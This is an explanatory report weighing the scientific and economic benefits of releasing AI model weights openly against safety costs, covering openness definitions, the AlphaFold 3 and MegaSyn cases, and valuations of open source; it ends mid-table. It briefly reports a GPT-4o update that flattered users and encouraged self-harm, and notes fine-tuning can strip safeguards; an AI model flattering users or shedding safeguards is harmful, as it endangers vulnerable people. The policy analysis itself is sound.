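# Deciding whether to release a powerful AI model openly: weighing scientific and economic benefits against public-safety costs

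## What it means to release a model openly

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, describes weights as learned parameters that combine with the model's architecture to turn an input into an output. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API). If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge.

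Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, and an attacker might use it to remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken safeguards by accident.

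### Open source, open weights and fully open

Much of the vocabulary comes from open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, run, change and share under a license. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 96% of the world's code bases contain open-source software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition and a list of approved licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The definition requires developers to supply the source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. That form is obvious for ordinary software, because people write the code and others can edit it. AI models had no settled equivalent, because people don't write the weights and can't read them like a program.

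The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make these freedoms practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

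Training data was the most disputed part of the definition. Critics wanted developers to publish all of it so that outsiders could fully reproduce a model and check how it came to behave as it does. OSI replied, in its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data, and that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as patient records. It argued that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the definition does not require developers to release training data, but OSI's explanation is somewhat stricter. Developers must share data that anyone may legally redistribute, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. With that description, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure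 from its own patients' records.

The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation and its collaborators, goes further on data. White and colleagues separate two properties that the word "open" tends to blur: completeness, meaning how many parts of the project the developer publishes, and openness, meaning whether the licenses on those parts allow unrestricted use. They list 17 parts and sort releases into three classes:

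- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": all of this plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science": all of this plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper, and weights saved at intermediate points in training.

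A restrictive license on a required part disqualifies a release even from Class III, so many popular models fall outside the framework. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no license. They also argue that software licenses fit weights poorly because weights are data. It remains unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and OSI takes no position.

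Few prominent models meet either standard in full. When volunteers tried out OSI's definition, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about data that OSI asks for. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, points to Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all of it. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

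A model released in that way is "fully open" in the sense that matters most for science. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, instead uses the phrase for any model under an OSI-approved license, whether or not the data comes with it. To know what "open source" or "fully open" means for a particular model, a reader has to check which files the developer published and what the license allows.

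### What users gain and what developers give up

The degree of openness determines both what a user can do and which controls the developer keeps. The table compares four common arrangements.

| What the developer offers | What a user can do | Monitoring | Bans | Patches | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | Send inputs, receive outputs, build products on the service | Yes | Yes | Reach all users at once | Yes |
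| Fine-tuning through the service | Also adapt the model with new examples, without holding the weights | Yes | Yes | Reach all users, though adapted versions may need new tests | Yes |
| Weights | Run the model privately, examine its internals, fine-tune it without limits, keep copies | Not of private copies | No | Reach only users who choose to install them | Only from official download pages |
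| Weights with data and code | Also retrain the model, trace its behaviour to its data, check the developer's account | Not of private copies | No | Reach only users who choose to install them | Only from official download pages |

The controls in the upper rows are real but imperfect. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company running a service can verify users, limit their usage and block them at any time. But attackers can steal access keys, and monitoring creates privacy problems for customers who submit sensitive material. The paper also notes that fine-tuning through a service can override a closed model's safeguards. However, the developer can still shut down the altered version.

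Publishing a model's weights causes nearly all of the developer's loss of control over it. Publishing the training data and code as well reduces that control only a little further, although attackers may learn something from them too. The data and code matter a great deal for scientific checking, because nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone. A developer that publishes only the weights therefore accepts most of the risk of openness while providing only part of its scientific value. Developers may still have good reason to withhold data that is private, copyrighted or dangerous in itself.

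People who are permitted to run a model may still lack the hardware. Small models can run on a personal computer, but Solaiman and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The largest models have grown since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Users can rent hardware or have a hosting company run the model for them, though the company can monitor what they do. Unmonitored use of the largest models is therefore easiest for organisations with money and technical staff, including malicious ones.

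### Why an open release is permanent

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing risks that included a flood of spam, and published the weights nine months later, as RedMonk recounts in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Meta has since moved from its open-weight Llama models to a closed model called Muse Spark, but this did not affect the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

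To recall an open-weight model, a developer would have to recall its derivatives as well as the original files. People fine-tune these models, compress them, combine them with other models and publish the results under new names. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that Hugging Face held more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series by late 2026. If Alibaba discovered a dangerous flaw in a Qwen model, it could publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it could not make anyone switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

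A developer that wrongly withholds a safe model therefore deprives people of its benefits but can release it the next day, whereas one that wrongly releases a dangerous model cannot undo the release and can only try to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than developers of closed ones, because they have fewer ways to intervene later. Their framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, so the conclusion does not come only from opponents of openness.

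Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open weights. The company behind a closed model can change it without notice, raise its price, or retire it. A researcher with a downloaded copy can run exactly the same model years later, and a business does not have to worry that a supplier will cut it off. Delaying a release by several months can also mean going that long without a useful medical or security tool. The fact that a release cannot be undone is a reason to gather more evidence first, but it does not by itself show that the release would be a mistake.

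### Open-weight models in December 2026

More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). American developers include Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as OpenAI and Google, which publish smaller open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face data reported by 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

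The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag with a combined benchmark score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, Raschka calculated the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

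The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before the Kimi weights came out on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows each day until a stronger open-weight model reduces it, which is why single figures vary so much. Earlier models on Raschka's chart were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they were released.

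Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. For both reasons, three months probably underestimates how far open models trail the true frontier. The lag in a particular ability, such as hacking, may also differ from the lag in general ability.

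If other developers keep publishing weights at the present pace, a company that withholds its best model delays the open availability of similar abilities by only months. Those months may still be valuable if people use them to repair software or prepare defences. The reasoning is different for a developer whose model would be the strongest open-weight model in the world, because releasing it would shorten that delay.

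### Who decides, and in what order

Most releases need no elaborate review. Hugging Face held nearly three million public models in July 2026, and 华尔街见闻 reports that about 86% of them had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The hard cases are models close to the frontier in an ability that could cause serious harm. These can include small models specialised in biology as well as large general ones.

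Several kinds of organizations take part in the decision. A company that develops a model decides directly and usually has the best test results, but it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A university group may have to decide with no security staff to consult. Journals take part when they require shared weights for publication, and funders take part when they make sharing weights a condition of a grant, often before the model exists. A regulator sets rules for many releases at once and has to consider what developers in other countries will do.

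All of them can follow the same steps. They first estimate how much more open weights would benefit science and the economy than access through a service would. Next they estimate the marginal risk, which is the danger the release would add to what people can already do with existing models and tools. They have skilled testers modify the model as an attacker would and measure the worst it can do. They then add safeguards that are hard to remove from a downloaded copy, and test again. After that they judge whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the model, and compare the expected benefits and harms on a common scale. They then choose a form of release, which may be full publication, a delay, or something in between, such as access for approved researchers. Before acting they check what the law requires, and if the evidence is still too weak to decide, they can keep the weights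 closed while they collect more.

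## Estimating what science gains

The scientific argument for open weights grew out of an older one about research software. When a result depends on a computer program, other researchers can test it properly only if they have the program. With the code they can rerun the analysis, look for mistakes, and adapt it to new questions.

A written description of a program is a poor substitute for its code. Ordinary language is ambiguous about details such as the order of operations or which version of a formula to use, so two competent programmers can follow the same description and write programs that give different answers. Even a perfect description would not reveal mistakes in the original program, and software typically contains one to ten errors per thousand lines. Computers also round numbers, and small rounding errors can build up in long calculations such as weather forecasts.

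Publishing code does not guarantee that a second team will get exactly the same numbers, because identical code can give different results on different machines. But without the code, a team that gets different numbers cannot tell whether the cause is a mistake, an ambiguous description or the machine. Journals were slow to accept this argument for releasing code. In 2011, *Nature* did not require authors to release code if they described their methods in enough detail for others to write their own.

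### How often researchers can rerun published work

In February 2011 the journal *Science* adopted a policy requiring authors to supply their data and code to anyone who asks. Stodden and colleagues tested the policy by requesting both for a random sample of 204 later papers (*An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, 2018). They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and reproduced the findings of 26%.

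Publishing the code in advance removes that obstacle but leaves others. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks, documents that combine code with its explanation and output, from the public code repositories of 3,467 publications. They used an automatic process to rerun the Python notebooks that listed the other software they needed. That software installed successfully for 10,388 notebooks. Only 1,203 of these ran without an error, and 879, or about 8% of the 10,388, gave the same results as the original. Most failures came from poor records of which software a notebook depended on. A researcher could repair some of these by hand, so the share reproducible with effort is probably higher.

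The best evidence that sharing helps comes from SCORE, a large project on the credibility of social and behavioural science. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the results for 143 papers whose analyses the project tried to repeat. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

| What the analysts had | Exactly the same numbers | The same or close |
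|---|---|---|
| The original data and code | 77% | 91% |
| The original data only | 43% | 73% |
| A dataset they rebuilt from public sources | 11% | 38% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript of *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues). Its figures for papers with both data and code are two or three percentage points lower than those in the published version. "Close" means within 15% of the original figures. The middle row covers only about 22 papers, and researchers who share their code may be more careful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to sharing, though a good part of it probably can. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that require every author to share data and code, and reproduced more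 than 85% of the claims.

Rerunning an analysis shows that the result follows from the data, but not that it is true. When SCORE teams retested 164 papers with new data, only 49% of the findings held up by the usual standard. Open code is good for exposing mistakes in getting from the data to the result, but has little effect on other kinds of error.

These figures all concern analysis code rather than AI models, but documentation matters for models too. If a developer posts weights without recording the software, settings and prompts behind its published results, other researchers will have much the same trouble reproducing those results as Samuel and Mietchen had with most of the notebooks they tested.

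### What open weights add

Open weights let researchers repeat a study on exactly the same model, which a closed service may not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then reverted to an earlier version because outside testers had found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The reversal protected users, but a psychologist who had measured the updated model's answers through the public service could no longer repeat the measurement. A company can avoid this problem by promising to keep dated versions of a closed model available, which would be enough for many studies if researchers trusted the promise.

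Access to the weights also lets scientists do interpretability research, which studies how the calculations inside a model produce its output. They record the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, change some of them, and observe what happens to the answer. They can't do this through an ordinary API, which returns only the answer. Tse and colleagues say this work needs direct access to the weights, as does some research on making models behave as intended. They add that testers with the weights can attack a model using the same tools as real attackers. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

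The third gain is that researchers can run the model where their data is kept. Privacy rules or an ethics committee may prevent a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company. If the hospital has the weights, it can run the model on its own computers, offline if necessary. The gain is largest for models small enough to run on the hospital's own hardware, since renting machines may bring back the privacy problem. Having the weights also lets researchers fine-tune the model on text they have collected in languages that commercial developers neglect.

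### What weights alone do not give

Some scientific questions about a model are about how it was trained. Suppose an open-weight model answers 90% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. The score means little if the exam was in the training data, and researchers can't reliably determine that from the weights. They need the data, or at least a detailed description of it, and often the training code too, to answer questions like this one, to learn why the model treats two groups of patients differently, or to find out whether a smaller dataset would have worked as well.

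Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, partly because developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do so. They argue that studying open-weight safety depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. A developer that plans to publish only the weights should therefore leave research on training out of its estimate of benefits.

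### AlphaFold 3

The best-known recent dispute over openness in science concerned a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. Proteins carry out much of the activity in living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted those shapes, and the company published the model's code and weights. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

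*Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues on 8 May 2024 without the model's code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a free website, which allowed ten predictions a day, accepted a restricted range of small molecules, and barred commercial use. The paper's supplement described the method in pseudocode, which outlines a program but cannot be run on a computer.

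Within a week, ten scientists had written an open letter to the journal. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims because the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that nobody could then be sure it matched the original. By contrast, they wrote, other researchers had adapted AlphaFold 2's open code to design new proteins and to predict how several proteins assemble. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

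The journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said *Nature* sometimes allows authors to withhold code after weighing factors that include biosecurity, meaning the risk that someone will use biology to cause harm. But the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. A commercial motive is at least as plausible, since Isomorphic Labs uses such predictions to develop drugs and the website's terms kept Isomorphic's competitors out.

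After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers announced that they would release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, just over six months after publication. The release included the code for running the model but not the code for training it. The code's license at first allowed only non-commercial use, but by June 2026 the code was under the open-source license Apache 2.0. The weights were not. Researchers have to apply for them on a form, and the company grants access "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to the project's public code page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*. The terms limit the weights to non-commercial work by or for organisations such as universities and public research institutes, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Applicants wait between a few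 hours and a few days for an answer, according to a guide for researchers at Boston University.

*Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024), published in *Nature*, reported that by June 2024, before the release, several groups were already trying to build open versions. One independent version is OpenFold3, described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Woody Sherman, who chairs the executive committee behind OpenFold3, works at the drug company Psivant Therapeutics. Drug companies had the most to gain from an alternative because DeepMind's terms exclude them.

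The total harm from the six-month delay is hard to calculate, but parts of it are clear. A peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper wanted to test the program but could not. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the program was available only through its website during CASP16, the 2024 round of a blind contest in which teams predict molecular structures that are not yet public. At ten predictions a day, a laboratory would have needed 1,000 days to run 10,000. Scientists also spent time and computing power rebuilding something that already existed, although the rebuilt versions have lasting value for people who cannot use the original. The delay mattered very little to biologists who needed only a few structures made of common molecules, because the website provided them free.

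Most of this damage arose because outside scientists could not run the model themselves, and repairing it did not require fully open weights. From November 2024 an academic group could get the code and weights within days, which met most of the letter's practical objections. The case is therefore good evidence that a website alone was too little for science, but weaker evidence that universities needed unrestricted weights. It also suggests that a developer with a real biosecurity concern could not have relied on secrecy for long, because the published description was detailed enough for others to start rebuilding the model within weeks.

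### MegaSyn

Sometimes the concern about harm is much more concrete. MegaSyn, drug-design software from the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, proposes new molecules with useful properties. Its developers had thought of toxicity only as something to avoid. When the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological threats asked them how such software might be misused, they tested their own. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that in less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

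MegaSyn's molecules were only computer predictions. The team did not make any of them or work out how to make them, which is itself a difficult step. Still, the test showed that the ability that made MegaSyn useful for medicine could also be used to cause harm. The company already controlled access to the software because it was a commercial product, and its scientists said they would put restrictions or a controlled interface on future models.

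Because of this decision, outsiders can't fully check the experiment, which is the same complaint Wankowicz and colleagues made about AlphaFold 3. But publishing everything needed to rerun the test would also have let readers repeat it for other purposes. Chemists who wanted MegaSyn for ordinary drug design could get most of the benefit through a controlled interface, so full publication would have helped them only modestly while creating a specific danger for everyone else. The restriction gave limited protection, because similar open-source programs and public toxicity data already existed. Developers can also change the model itself. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data.

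The two cases differ mainly in the evidence behind the restriction. MegaSyn's developers had tested for a particular harm and found it. In the public argument over AlphaFold 3, the journal's editor, rather than the developer, raised biosecurity, and only as a general consideration. An editor or funder who hears that a model is too dangerous to share can reasonably ask what test led to that conclusion.

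### Crediting a release with the right benefits

Supporters of a release often count everything that scientists might do with a model. Much of that research would go ahead anyway through a website, an API or an arrangement for approved researchers. A fairer estimate takes four steps:

1. List the research uses of the model, with a rough number of projects for each. Requests from scientists and the record of earlier models are better guides than the developer's own hopes.
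2. Mark the uses that need the weights, such as studying internals, working with data that cannot leave a building, or keeping a fixed copy for later checks. Leave out projects that need only the model's answers, and those that would need the training data or code as well.
3. Subtract the uses that vetted access would serve, meaning access for researchers whom the developer or another body has approved. Count only a programme that exists or that someone has committed to run.
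4. Credit the release with whatever remains.

AlphaFold 3 is a good test case because vetted users already have access to it. The table estimates what science would gain if Google DeepMind made the weights fully open under June 2026 conditions.

| Research use | Does it need the weights? | Does vetted access serve it? | Credit for opening the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a few structures of common molecules | No, the website is enough | Not needed | None |
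| Checking the model's accuracy on thousands of molecules at a university | Yes | Yes | Only the days saved in waiting |
| Studying new drug-like molecules at a university | Yes | Yes | Only the days saved in waiting |
| Studying new drug-like molecules for a company | Yes | No, the terms exclude it | Full |
| Passing a modified version of the weights to other laboratories | Yes | No, users must get the weights directly from Google | Full |
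| Retraining the model to test its design | The weights are not enough | No | None, because this needs the training code |

Suppose a survey found 1,000 planned projects, of which 700 needed only the model's website and another 240 could get the weights by filling in a form. Only the remaining 60 would count as gains from the release. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a survey's total can overstate the gain. Company research must also be counted only once, as a gain to either science or the economy.

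In May 2024, when no vetted access existed, all 240 of those projects would have counted in favour of openness, bringing the total to 300. The estimate should reflect the access available at the time, so a developer cannot lower it by pointing to a programme it might set up one day, and supporters of openness should not keep using the 2024 figure once a programme has started. Existing open models can also reduce the estimated benefit. If OpenFold3 served 40 of the remaining 60 projects equally well, opening AlphaFold 3 would add only 20. Assessing the marginal risk of a release requires the same comparison with what people already have.

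The procedure is biased against openness because it leaves out uses that nobody has thought of yet. Before AlphaFold 2 came out, a list of its uses might well have missed some of the methods that other scientists later built from its code. Many of those scientists would have passed a vetting process, but methods spread faster when each group can share its modified version without asking permission. A sensible correction is to add an allowance for unplanned uses, based on what happened after comparable releases, and to state it separately so readers can see how much of the total depends on it.

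Vetted access can also fail the researchers a developer least wants to help. Tse and colleagues count it as a benefit of open weights that outsiders can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. A scientist who does this with weights from the developer depends on its goodwill for access to the next model, and may soften a critical finding or choose another subject. If the developer alone decides who gets access, then in step 3 this research should count as only partly served by vetted access. If a university consortium or a public body decides instead, more of it can be subtracted from the total.

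## Estimating what the economy gains

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software is free, so this method values it at zero, even when thousands of firms depend on it. Economists therefore have to estimate its value indirectly.

Open-weight models are newer than open-source software, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern them, notes that few studies have measured their economic effect. It infers the effect from research on open-source software instead. That inference needs care because the figures for software, though very large, can change more than a thousandfold with a single assumption, and AI models lose their value much faster than software does.

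### The cost of rewriting the code

A well-known estimate puts the value of open-source software at $8.8 trillion. It comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper that the Linux Foundation sponsored. In place of the missing price, they used the cost of writing the code again. Wladawsky-Berger, in a blog post about the paper, and Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, describe the method, which has four steps:

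1. Find out which packages firms use. A package is a piece of code that other programs can build on. One dataset, Census II, comes from companies that scan their customers' software for license problems and security flaws, and it covers tens of thousands of firms. The other, BuiltWith, covers the code behind nearly nine million websites.
2. Estimate what each package would cost to write. Hoffmann and colleagues counted its lines of code, converted them into hours of work with a standard formula called COCOMO II, and multiplied the hours by programmers' wages around the world.
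3. Add up the cost of writing every package once. The total is $4.15 billion. This is the supply-side value, the bill if all the widely used code disappeared and programmers had to write it again for everyone to share.
4. Multiply the cost of each package by the number of firms that use it, then add up the results. The total is $8.8 trillion. This is the demand-side value, the bill if every firm had to write its own copy of every package it uses.

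Under different assumptions, the supply-side value ranges from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion, and the demand-side value from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The demand-side value is roughly 2,100 times the supply-side value at both ends of the range and in the middle. The range therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about what code costs to write, but not about the assumption that the average piece of code would be written about 2,100 times over.

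Hoffmann and colleagues also concluded that without open-source software firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. They estimated that firms spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times as much. But this sum adds a one-off cost to a yearly one, since a firm that rewrote its open-source code could use the new version for years. If the code lasted five years, the $8.8 trillion would come to $1.76 trillion a year, and firms would spend about 1.5 times as much as they do now, leaving aside maintenance.

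About 3,000 programmers, or 5% of the total, created over 93% of this code's supply-side value and 96% of its demand-side value. Wladawsky-Berger calls them 5% of the world's programmers, but 3,000 is 5% of only 60,000, so the percentage must refer to the developers in the data. Averages can mislead anyone valuing open releases, because a few packages account for nearly all the benefit and a typical one adds very little.

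### Would every firm write its own copy?

Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry, objected that the $8.8 trillion estimate does not account for the fact that firms could buy programs they cannot get free instead of writing them. If open-source software disappeared, other companies would write replacements and sell each one to many customers.

Suppose a software package costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 firms use it. A vendor that sold it would also spend $200 per customer on sales and support.

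| What happens without the free package | What each firm pays | What all firms pay |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm writes its own copy | $100,000 | $200 million |
| One vendor writes it and charges just enough to cover its costs | $250 | $500,000 |
| One vendor writes it, has no competitors, and charges $20,000 | $20,000 | $40 million |

The package and its users are the same in every row, but the total varies by a factor of 400. If another 2,000 firms adopted the package, the first total would double to $400 million, while the second would rise only to $900,000. In the third row, most of the money is the vendor's profit, which passes from the firms to the vendor's owners and so is not a loss to the economy as a whole.

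Some firms would do without the package. A firm that values the package at $5,000 won't spend $100,000 on writing a copy, so losing the package costs the firm $5,000. The demand-side method would still record a loss of $100,000.

Hoffmann and colleagues did consider a single vendor, in an appendix. According to Whitacre, their estimate for that case was $177 million, about 1/50,000 of $8.8 trillion. Whitacre concluded that firms would spend almost nothing extra if open-source software did not exist, but this overcorrects. A payment of $177 million would not cover the $4.15 billion cost of writing the code once, so vendors would have to collect that amount many times over. Vendors without competitors could also charge far more than their costs.

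The cost of replacement therefore lies between $4.15 billion, the least that somebody would have to spend, and $8.8 trillion, the most that the firms in the data would have to spend. Where it falls depends mainly on how strongly vendors would compete. Firms rarely write their own operating systems or databases when they can buy them, so the true figure is probably a small fraction of $8.8 trillion.

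### Effects on output

Replacement cost leaves out some benefits. Free web-server software, for example, helped make the commercial internet possible, and many internet firms might never have started if they had needed to pay for every component. To include effects like these, economists can compare how much open-source code different economies produce with how fast those economies grow.

*The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, a 2021 study by Blind, Böhm and colleagues for the European Commission, estimated how open source affects economic output. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, and the effect on the European economy was between €65 billion and €95 billion. The study also predicted that a 10% increase in contributions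 to open-source code would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP each year and lead to more than 600 additional technology start-ups.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The EU's output in 2018, when the United Kingdom was still a member, was about €16 trillion, and 0.4% to 0.6% of that is €64 billion to €96 billion. So a 10% increase in contributions appears to be worth almost exactly as much as the whole effect of open source. The headline range most likely describes the effect of such an increase rather than the total. The European Commission's abstract of the study also gives a ratio of costs to benefits of "above 1:4". Comparing €1 billion with €65 billion would give 1:65, so the abstract's ratio presumably includes many costs besides what companies invested.

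*Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 econometric study estimating that open-source software will add about 2.2% to world GDP in the long run, or more than $2 trillion a year. Such estimates include benefits that replacement cost leaves out. But countries with many skilled programmers tend both to contribute more code and to grow for other reasons, and statistical methods can only partly separate those reasons from the effect of the code.

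These studies measure different things. The $8.8 trillion is a one-off cost for firms around the world, the €65 billion to €95 billion is an effect on Europe's output, and the 2.2% is a yearly effect on world output. The studies all find that open-source software is worth far more than it costs to write, but none provides a multiplier that someone could apply to an AI model.

### What open-weight models save their users

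The most detailed estimate for models comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle, who also co-wrote the $8.8 trillion study, works for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Linux Foundation. The paper's data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for paid API access to language models. Developers pay per token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

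| May to September 2025 | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Share of tokens | About 21% | About 79% |
| Share of revenue | About 4% | About 96% |
| Average score on a test of graduate-level science, with closed models set at 100 | About 90 | 100 |

Competition explains much of the difference in price. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could sell access to the closed model GPT-5, while 16 companies competed to sell access to the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

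Nagle and Yue then asked how much users could have saved. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price. When they found such a model, they calculated what the closed model's users would have paid it for the same number of tokens. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement. They applied the middle figure of 70.6% to a market estimated at $35.1 billion, which gave savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size gave savings of $20 billion to $48 billion.

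The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but did not, though people often quote it as the value of open models. Nagle and Yue also estimated what open models had actually saved, by supposing that their users had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, or about a seventieth to a twentieth of the unrealised savings. The amount is small because open models had a small share of the market and many of their users could have switched to inexpensive closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

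Even the unrealised savings cannot all be credited to openness. Nagle and Yue point out that some users could have cut their bills by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one. Others may have had good reasons not to switch. A firm that has spent months adjusting its software to one model has to test everything again when it changes models, and benchmarks may not capture differences in reliability or safety. Managers may also want a large supplier they can hold responsible. If these reasons are worth as much to users as the price difference, the real loss is close to zero. If users hadn't heard of the alternatives, or wrongly believed that running a Chinese model on their own computers would send data to China, much of the $24.8 billion was a real loss.

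### How the market changed in 2026

Some firms have since collected the savings. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Taboga also calculated how use of OpenRouter had changed:

| Week beginning | Tokens processed, all models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
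|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
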